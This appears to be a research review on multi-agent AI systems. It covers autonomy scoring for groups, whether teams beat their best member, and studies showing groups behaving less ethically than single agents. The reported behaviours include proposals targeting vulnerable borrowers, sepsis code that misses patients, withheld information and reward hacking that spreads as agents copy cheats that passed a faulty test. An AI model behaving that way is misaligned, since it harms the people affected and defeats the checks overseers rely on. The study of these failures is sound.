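A third possible condition is that the group's level must lie between those of its lowest and highest members. Cauchy defined a mean this way in 1821, as Marichal and Mesiar note. The shop's efficacy is above that of its highest member, and the autonomy of the group with the queue is below that of its lowest. An even weaker condition is that a group whose members are all at one level should be at that level too. The ring, in which each agent approves the next one's actions, violates this condition because its members are all at A.2 relative to their nearest principals, while the group is at A.4.

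A rule that gives A.4 to any group of ten A.2 agents would be wrong when a person supervises the agents one by one, because that group is at A.2.

### Why members' scores are not enough

A more careful version of this comparison gives a general argument against rules that use only members' scores. It compares two groups with the same two agents, each of which needs the other's approval before it acts. In the open group, approved work goes straight to customers. In the gated group, a person must also approve whatever leaves the group.

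1. A rule that uses only members' scores gives the same result for any two groups whose members have the same scores.
2. The members of the open group have the same scores as the members of the gated group.
3. The gated group is less autonomous than the open group.
4. Any such rule is therefore wrong about at least one of the two groups.

The first claim is true by definition. The difference in autonomy follows from the published scales if the person actually checks the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would class the gated group's user as an approver and the open group's user as an observer. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the gated group would be at A.3 and the open group at A.4.

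The claim that the members' scores are the same is easier to dispute. It holds if the assessor measures autonomy relative to the nearest principal, because both pairs of agents do the same work under each other's supervision. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent's profile depends on how people deploy it, and an agent whose work a person checks is deployed differently from one whose work goes straight to customers. If the assessor instead measures autonomy relative to any human, the gated group's members might be at A.3 and the open group's at A.4. The maximum would then give the correct score for both groups.

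This objection holds for the example, but it doesn't show that a rule would save work. The assessor can lower the gated members' scores only after finding out that a person approves whatever leaves the group, and that fact is already enough to determine the group's score.

The objection also requires a very broad definition of deployment. Suppose each agent can spend up to £600 a day, and a person must approve any spending that takes the pair's total above £1,000, so neither agent can trigger the check alone. For the members' scores to reflect the check, the assessor would have to treat one agent's spending as part of the other's deployment. If deployment includes every fact about the group, members' scores can contain any information about the group, and some rule for combining them will always work. But the assessor must then study the whole group to score even one member.

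The argument still allows a rule that also uses the group's topology. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that safety is a property of how models interact rather than of each model separately, which is a reason to include topology.

### A threshold based on autonomy and topology

Tibebu and Shemtaga's main result uses the members' scores and the group's topology. It is meant to identify when a group of people and AI agents becomes too autonomous for anyone to divide responsibility properly among its members.

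The four measures of autonomy are numerical rather than ordinal, so multiplying them can make sense. Epistemic autonomy, $\alpha^E$, is how far an agent's beliefs are statistically independent of its supervisor's. Executive autonomy, $\alpha^X$, is the probability that the agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve. Evaluative autonomy is how far the agent's preferences differ from the supervisor's, and social autonomy depends on how many of the agent's messages it sends on its own initiative.

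The threshold uses only epistemic and executive autonomy. For each AI agent in a feedback loop that includes at least one person, the rule multiplies the two, and then takes the lowest product as the group's score:

$$\hat{\Lambda} = \min_i \, \alpha^X_i \, \alpha^E_i, \qquad \hat{\Lambda}^* = 1 - \frac{1}{|C_{\min}|}$$

Here $|C_{\min}|$ is the number of members in the smallest such loop. In the shop, the coordinator sends the owner a summary and the owner can send back new instructions. This loop has two members, so the threshold is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. No other agent exchanges messages with the owner, so only the coordinator counts. If its executive autonomy is 0.75 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, the group scores 0.6, which is above the threshold.

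According to the theorem, no division of responsibility above the threshold can meet four requirements for every type of outcome: only those who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility, nobody bears more than they could foresee, at least one member bears a significant share, and the shares add up to 100%. According to the paper, nobody in the loop can foresee its joint outcomes with a probability above $1 - \hat{\Lambda}$, or 40% in the shop. The owner and the coordinator can therefore bear at most 80% between them, which leaves at least 20% unassigned. If only people can bear responsibility, the owner can bear at most 40%, which leaves at least 60% unassigned.

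The limit on foresight is wrong for common outcomes. If the loop leads to customer complaints in 90% of weeks, the owner can give complaints a 90% probability without knowing anything about the coordinator's beliefs. The paper's appendix includes a term for how common an outcome is in the two-agent case, but the theorem's limit drops it. If the term were restored, the owner and coordinator could share full responsibility for the complaints.

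Limiting each member's responsibility to the probability they could foresee causes problems for rare outcomes, even without AI. If two people cause an accident that had a 1% chance of happening, they can bear only 2% of the responsibility between them. The paper claims that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but this assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%. It would be more plausible to require that someone could have foreseen that kind of harm, however unlikely it was.

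The measure of epistemic autonomy also does not distinguish agreement from control. If the owner and the coordinator form the same beliefs from the same sales figures, the coordinator's epistemic autonomy is close to zero, and so is the group's score, even if the coordinator makes every decision itself.

Taking the minimum makes the score easy to lower. Suppose the shop adds a spelling checker that sends queries to the owner and receives answers, and the product for this agent is 0.05. The group's score drops from 0.6 to 0.05, although the coordinator is as free as before. The owner could instead have an assistant pass on the weekly summary. The smallest loop would then have three members, the threshold would rise to about 0.67, and the group's score would be below it.

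Tibebu and Shemtaga's figures imply that smaller loops put more systems over the threshold, which is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten, although they write the opposite. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems. The paper gives a worked example of how a rule could account for topology, but its score is not a sound measure of a group's autonomy.

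### Scoring the group directly

An assessor can apply the single-system scales to the group itself instead of combining members' scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did this with Waymo's car, without separately scoring its radar, cameras and planning software. For the open and gated groups, the assessor only has to ask who must approve what leaves the group.

One drawback of direct scoring is that nobody can test a complex group completely. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every agent with unlimited resources, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Limiting the agent's memory and running time makes the question answerable in principle, but a tester who can only observe the agent's choices may have to check every possible state of its history. A history with room for ten entries, each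 with ten possible values, has 10 billion possible states. Two such agents together could have up to 10 billion times as many.

These are worst cases, and they apply to single agents too, so they don't justify going back to combining members' scores. Some scores also need much less testing. Autonomy, for example, depends largely on permissions and approvals that an assessor can look up.

For the rest, the assessor can settle for an estimate. Franco and Gershenson suggest a weaker standard of safety, under which an agent must be unlikely to do anything dangerous within a set number of steps, given the requests it will probably receive. If a group does nothing dangerous in 300 independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that it would act dangerously in fewer than 1% of similar trials. If the group's members or topology change, the assessor may need to run another 300 trials.

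A group score also doesn't show what to change. The shop owner can tell from E.4 that the group can make lasting changes to the live site, but needs the members' scores and permissions to see that removing the release agent's access would prevent them.

Members' scores can also reduce the amount of testing. A group's joint empowerment is never lower than any one member's, so an assessor who knows the release agent is at E.3 can start by checking whether the group reaches E.4.

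## Evidence on whether groups of agents outperform their best member

Researchers who test groups directly mostly measure task success, such as the share of questions a group answers correctly. Task success differs from agenticness, but these experiments are the best evidence on whether working together gives agents abilities that none of them has alone. The results vary with the kind of task and with which single agent researchers compare the group to.

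### Choosing a fair comparison

Comparing a group with its average member makes the group look better than it is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four models averaged 17.6% working alone and scored 28% as a group. But GPT-5 alone scored 29%, so using only GPT-5 would have worked at least as well as using the group.

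Pappu and colleagues use the term "weak synergy" for a group that at least matches its average member. Strong synergy is a more useful standard because it requires the group to match its best member. But a tie is enough to meet it, so strong synergy does not show that a group outperforms its best member.

Four agents that discuss a question for several rounds also use far more computation than one agent that answers it once. If the group does better, the single agent might have done equally well with the same amount of computation, by thinking for longer or making several attempts. The most demanding comparison therefore gives the best member as much computation as the whole group uses. Fan and colleagues' measure of collaboration gain does this, but few experiments do.

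### Four agents discussing a question

In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, four agents first answered separately. They then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and voted. No agent had a special role. The researchers measured how far the group fell short with a relative synergy gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\max_t f(a_t) - f(\text{group})}{\max_t f(a_t)}$$

Here $f$ is performance and $a_t$ is one member. The reported gaps on five sets of questions range from 6.3% to 41.1%. The largest is on Humanity's Last Exam, where $(47.5 - 28)/47.5 \approx 41.1\%$.

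The 47.5% figure, however, is the share of questions that at least one of the four members answered correctly. A hypothetical agent that always picked the right member to believe would get this score, but no actual member did. The gap to GPT-5's actual score of 29% is only 3.4%. The table gives the accuracy of each alternative.

| Questions | Average member | Best member | Group | Group told which member to trust | At least one member correct |
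|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 77.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The groups scored below their best member on all five question sets. The shortfall was 10.5 points on MATH-500 but two points or less on the other four, and with 100 questions per set, differences that small could easily be chance. Discussion did not help the groups beat their best member, but these results don't show that it did them much harm.

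Pappu and colleagues also asked whether groups fail to identify their expert or fail to use the expert's knowledge. They told some groups which member was best placed to answer each question. The improvement measures the failure to identify the expert, and the remaining shortfall from the expert's score measures the failure to use the expert's knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, groups scored 28 when they weren't told and 36 when they were, while the expert scored 47.5. Failing to identify the expert therefore accounts for 8 points of the gap, and failing to use the expert's knowledge accounts for 11.5.

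They conclude that the main problem is failing to use expertise. The clearest example is a task in which agents rank 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items. Alone, it made a ranking error of about 15. Its group's error was 25.1 when nobody knew who the expert was and 25.4 when everybody did. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the error was only 16.2, so discussion did not cause the larger errors by itself. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and groups that compromised more did worse.

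The question sets support the conclusion less well. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, failing to identify the expert accounts for more of the shortfall than failing to use its expertise. Groups that knew which member was the expert also beat their best member on four of the five sets, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers chose the expert by checking which members had answered correctly, which no real group could do.

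Human teams seem to do better than agent teams at the ranking task once they know who their expert is. According to earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams with this knowledge reliably perform as well as their expert, while those without it usually beat only their average member. However, Pappu and colleagues did not run human teams under the same conditions, and the agents in this comparison were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that are now old.

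### Equal budgets on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues aimed to give groups and single agents the same budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four group topologies. One model was unavailable for two of the sets, which left 260 configurations. The table shows the best and worst group results they report, as changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

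| Task | Single agent | Best group result | Worst group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, –35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, –11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, –19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, –2.1% | Independent, –14.9% |
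| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, –39.1% | Independent, –70.0% |

The average change across all groups was –0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effects on its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. Working this way raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to split because each step depends on the last, as with the stone wall.

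The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say that all configurations had the same total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid groups, which had nearly the same success rate. This implies that the hybrid groups used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the groups' losses are more striking, and extra computing might explain part of their gains.

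### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the task, the AI model and the topology. Their best-known finding is that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from two of the model's terms. Write $P$ for the group's success rate, $P_1$ for the single agent's and $n$ for the number of agents, all in standardized units. With everything else in the model held constant, the effect of adding agents is

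$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \log(1+n)} = 0.040 - 0.236\,P_1$$

This is zero when $P_1 \approx 0.17$, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which is a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning is plausible, since a group can add little to an agent that already succeeds most of the time, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The exact threshold is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from –0.074 to 0.155, and varying that estimate alone across the interval would move the threshold from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The term that produces the threshold, $-0.236\,P_1$, is only suggestive after Kim and colleagues correct for testing many terms at once, although they call the threshold their most robust finding. The term that passes their strictest tests shows only that groups do better on tasks that single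 agents also find easier.

The threshold's predictions were correct for 94% of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. The averages in the table include exceptions, though. Decentralized groups improved on single agents that already completed 62.9% of office tasks, and centralized groups did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents completed only 34.4%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design and not a universal principle.

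The full statistical model has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting. A version with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model is better at ranking designs than at predicting success rates, and it picks the best of the five designs for 87% of the configurations left out.

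### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so independent groups failed 1.18 times as often. The 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of these failure rates, because even a group that failed every task would fail less than twice as often as single agents.

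The larger figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' steps. They suggest that a coordinator catches mistakes before they spread. For example, centralized groups left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent groups. But once the statistical model accounts for the other factors, error amplification by itself does not significantly predict success.

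### Why passing messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$ and pass to one another. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A summary of a contract cannot contain more information about the contract than the contract itself, and it may contain less. An ideal reader of $C$ would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$.

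The inequality assumes an ideal reader, but real models overlook details in long documents, and a shorter message from another agent may help them find what matters. Tran and Kiela accept that groups can catch up in such cases. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain only what the single agent could already see. When each member looks up different documents, as in the financial tasks, the messages can add new information.

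Tran and Kiela tested five group designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving groups and single agents the same number of tokens for thinking. Single agents matched or beat every design at all but the smallest budget, at which the models hardly reasoned. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best group design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a group only tied with a single agent despite using two to three times as much computing.

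### Groups that can check their results

The best recent evidence for groups comes from tasks on which a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to work on problems such as speeding up code or completing a formal proof. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of ten that shared an online forum but had no manager or assigned roles. All ran on Qwen3.8-27B.

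The researchers compared each team's score with the best score among ten agents that worked separately for the same time. This is a harder test than comparing the team with a typical member, because it uses the luckiest of the ten, chosen after the fact. The teams still scored higher on 8 of 12 tasks. On a task of classifying items in a network, teams averaged 79.0 out of 100, and the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1.

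Giving one agent more time would probably not have closed the gap. On the same task, doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points higher than one. Wang and colleagues tested longer sessions only on this task.

Scoring probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Pappu and colleagues. When an agent on the forum reported a better solution, the others could see its score and build on it. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In the Moon task, by contrast, the expert could only argue for its ranking, and the others had no way to check it. This explanation fits research on human groups. Pappu and colleagues note that such groups do well when a member who is right can demonstrate it to the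 rest.

When Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks where a single agent already did well. This fits the general idea behind the 45% threshold, but not the specific number.

When a manager agent assigned the work and the others could communicate only with it, teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents on the three tasks the researchers report. The agents spent time waiting for the manager, and discoveries spread only through it. But Kim and colleagues' centralized groups did best on financial analysis, so the evidence doesn't support a general conclusion that coordinators are good or bad.

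### How large a team should be

Adding agents does not reliably improve a team. Pappu and colleagues compared groups of two, four and eight on their ranking tasks and found that larger groups fell further behind the expert. But each group had only one expert, whose share of the votes dropped from half in a group of two to one-eighth in a group of eight. The experiment therefore doesn't show how adding equally good members would affect a group's performance.

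Wang and colleagues found that 100 equally capable agents did better as ten separate teams of ten than as a single team, by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they made the comparison. Members of a large team tend to copy the same solution, whereas separate teams explore different ones. The researchers ran very large teams only a few times each, so these percentages are rough.

A simple formula shows why several small teams can also beat 100 separate agents. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best result from $B$ agents in teams of $k$ is

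$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k \, a_{B/k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is a team's average score, $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation and $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On the network task, separate agents average 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten average 79.0 with 8.5. With $a_{100} \approx 2.51$ and $a_{10} \approx 1.54$, the expected best is about 81.7 for 100 separate agents and 92.1 for ten teams. Separate agents have more chances to get lucky, but they start from a much lower average. A single team of 100 has just one chance, so its expected score is only its average.

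*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested groups of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. This measure divides the group's total tokens by its number of agents and doesn't account for quality, so it doesn't show that eight agents did the best work. If one agent used 10,000 tokens to build an application and eight used 48,000 in total to build the same one, the average would fall to 6,000 per agent while total token use nearly quintupled.

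A separate test by Wu and colleagues did measure quality. A coordinated team with specialized roles completed an average of 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code. The team used about the same number of tokens but took about a third longer. The test covered only five applications, so the difference in quality may be due to chance.

The role of the extra agents can matter more than their number. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read. The lead agent ran on Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and its helpers ran on Luna, a much cheaper version. The team beat Sol working alone when Luna helpers explored how the program behaved, but it did worse than Sol alone and cost more when Luna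 helpers wrote the code.

The gain rose from 3.2% with two explorers to 7.1% with sixteen, but extra coders and testers stopped helping after four. Explorers bring the lead new information, while extra coders give it more pieces to fit together. However, Samway and colleagues did not match budgets. All-Sol teams cost three to seven times as much as one Sol agent, which might also have improved with that much more computing.

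Stronger members do not guarantee a stronger group either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while those on the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Both had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information from other agents even though they gained nothing by it.

### What task success shows about a profile

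Success rates are most relevant to generality, because a system's range includes only the tasks it does well enough. If the required standard is a 50% success rate, then by Kim and colleagues' figures financial analysis is within the range of a centralized group but not of a single agent, and the reverse is true of planning in Minecraft. The group gains one kind of task and loses another, so its level of generality might be the same as the single agent's.

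Strong synergy also compares the group with members working alone, whereas a profile scores each member as it operates in the group. This difference matters for Wang and colleagues' teams, where a team's score is that of the best solution any member submits. The member that submits it did better than it would have alone because it could use the others' discoveries. But that member has the same score as the team, so in a profile the team only equals its best member.

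A group can have more autonomy and efficacy than one of its members even if it succeeds less often. Suppose one of the shop's coders works alone, the owner approves each change, and 80% of its changes work as intended. The full group publishes fifty changes a day without asking anyone, and only 70% of them work. The group is less accurate, but it is more autonomous and affects customers more, partly because it publishes fifteen faulty changes a day. An assessor who looked only at accuracy might supervise the coder more closely than the group.

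Success is relevant to efficacy when the task itself is a way of gaining power over other systems. In one task, Wang and colleagues had agents try to exploit a security flaw in a web browser, and scored each attempt from 0 to 16 by how far the attack got. Single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. The researchers warn that safety tests of single agents may therefore understate what teams can do.

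## Evidence on whether groups behave as their members do alone

Testing agents one at a time can also mislead an assessor about how a group will behave. Two systems with the same abilities may make different choices, for example when profit conflicts with safety. To test for this difference between groups and single agents, researchers have given the same job to one agent and to a group whose members all run on the same model. The single agent sees the whole task, whereas each member of the group usually sees only part of it.

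### Business goals and ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents are consultants writing a proposal for a client, and each case resembles conduct that a US federal agency has penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and points out that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities who extend their loans or pay late fees.

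In each group, agents with different roles, such as a research director and a cost specialist, email one another over several rounds while one of them writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and simulates their discussion before writing its own. In the other two tasks, the agents build software.

Language models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave, so a low ethics score means the agents departed from their developer's standards.

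With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. The average ethics gap was 2.92 points, partly because single agents refused more of the jobs and a refusal gets nearly full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. In the bank's case, one agent working alone declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One group proposed finding customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators, which scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

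Because models did the grading, the gap might have reflected a preference for cautious wording. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. They judged what would happen if a company followed the proposal exactly, whatever its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the models. This is good evidence that the gap is real, but weaker evidence of its size, because only one person rated each proposal, the raters were not ethics experts, and their ratings correlated only moderately (0.57) with the models' scores.

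The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Members with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, rarely considered ethics, which is consistent with constraints getting lost when a task is divided. Other members did object, but their colleagues often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A group can carry on without a member that refuses, whereas the client gets no proposal if an agent working alone refuses.

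Some low scores look more like mistakes than choices. In one software task, the agents had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. One group's documentation listed both aims, but the agent that wrote the ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. No agent in the group noticed that the code contradicted the documentation.

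### Whether better models close the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A group might score higher with a better model simply because every agent behaves better, in which case the gap between groups and single agents would stay the same. To check, they fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 \, g m$$

where $g$ is 1 for a group and 0 for a single agent, and $m$ is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap is $\beta_1$ with the older model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with the newer one. The table gives both for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

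| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | –0.483 | –0.045 |
| Treating sepsis | –0.154 | –0.007 |
| Recommending news | –0.142 | –0.142 |

The gap almost disappeared on consulting and sepsis. On news, groups and single agents both improved by about 0.21, so the gap did not change.

OpenAI's models showed no clear gap between working alone and working in a group, but this isn't evidence that their groups behaved well. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly, so they were hardly working together.

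Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, continued this work with newer Claude models. Their basic team has one manager and eight coders, like the shop's group without its release agent. The manager divides the job into eight parts, and the coders don't message each other.

The team has to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

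No program can meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27, which costs

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 patients and therefore missing at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents know both targets and have to choose between them. Their safety score is the share of sepsis cases their program catches.

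The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on this task and on the news task. In the news task, the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | –59 points | –3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | –36 | –17 |
| Opus 4.6 | –35 | –12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | –1 | –14 |
| Opus 4.1 | –5 | –15 |

The gap shows no overall trend with model capability. On sepsis, it seems to grow as models become more capable, and Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap. But Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap on news. On the consulting tasks, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1, present to some extent with Opus 4.7 and smaller with the others.

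The sepsis results also weaken the hope that better models will solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found almost no gap with Opus 4.5, while Srinivasan and colleagues found a 35-point gap with its successor. Only Shen and colleagues' coders had to approve each other's work, so the change of model may not be the cause. But if a change in the team's procedures can produce a gap this large, we can learn little about one group by testing another that runs on a similar model.

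### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists first studied this in people. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes the classic experiment, in which people heard an apparent emergency during a discussion over headphones. The more bystanders there were, the slower and less likely each person was to help.

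In a team of coders, a fault can go unfixed because no coder takes responsibility for it. If each coder tests only its own part, nobody may run the finished program and notice that it misses patients. A coder that does notice may decide that the fault is outside its assignment. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, because changing other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data and whether any agent noticed that it was missing patients. If an agent noticed the missing patients, the model also recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else, argued that it didn't need fixing or ignored it. The model had to quote evidence from the transcript for each behaviour it recorded.

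With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the program, to discover harm, or to fix it. This is surprising because a team has nine agents, any of which could run the test. If a single agent tested its program 90% of the time, nine agents deciding independently would each need to test only about 23% of the time for the team to match it, since $1 - 0.77^9 \approx 0.90$.

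Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Averaged across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program. It fell to 16.8 when they also accounted for whether anyone discovered harm, and to 3.9 when they added whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for $(24.1 - 3.9)/24.1 \approx 84\%$ of the gap.

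This analysis doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them at random. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgement. But the pattern suggests that many teams did not knowingly choose the budget over the patients, and may have delivered a program without finding out how many patients it missed.

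Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the gap on the news task, where the same behaviours account for only 16% of it, which is not statistically significant. With Mythos Preview, none of the basic teams discovered that their program was recommending misinformation, yet they scored only 3 points below single agents. Evidently, a team can behave almost as well as a single agent without anyone checking the result.

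### Why a safety lead worked when review did not

If no agent takes responsibility for the whole program, one remedy is to assign that responsibility to a particular agent. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In other teams, the manager wrote a safety document specifying what the whole program must do to be safe, and gave it to every coder before work began. Other teams had a group chat, or both a lead and a document. The table shows average gains in safety score over the basic team, in points.

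| | Gain on sepsis | Share of that gain due to testing, discovery and fixing | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable approach. On sepsis, it brought teams running on all five models up to the level of single agents. On news, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the program and fixed problems more often. The document hardly affected how often teams did either, and it probably made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

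Some of these gains might have come simply from mentioning safety. To account for this, the researchers also tested single agents whose instructions stressed safety, and counted a team as successful only if it scored within the range of the two kinds of single agent.

Peer review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They did not measure why this failed, but one possible reason is that a reviewer receives one part at a time and can approve it or ask its author for changes. If every part does its own job but the finished program still discharges too many patients, no single author has an obvious mistake to correct. Shen and colleagues also saw reviewers run the existing tests and approve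 code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

Another comparison supports the idea that responsibility has to belong to someone in particular. The researchers told all eight coders in some teams that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it found, whichever part it came from. This gave each coder much the same duty as a safety lead, but it did not reliably close the gap either.

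Like a reviewer, the shop's release agent can withhold a change but not rewrite it. The owner might do better to make one coder responsible for how the whole site treats customers and let it change the other coders' work. That coder's goal complexity would rise because it would have to balance concerns that the other coders can ignore. The group's scores might stay the same even though its behaviour had improved.

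### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Tailoring code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

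Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of them cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and see which submissions the system had accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

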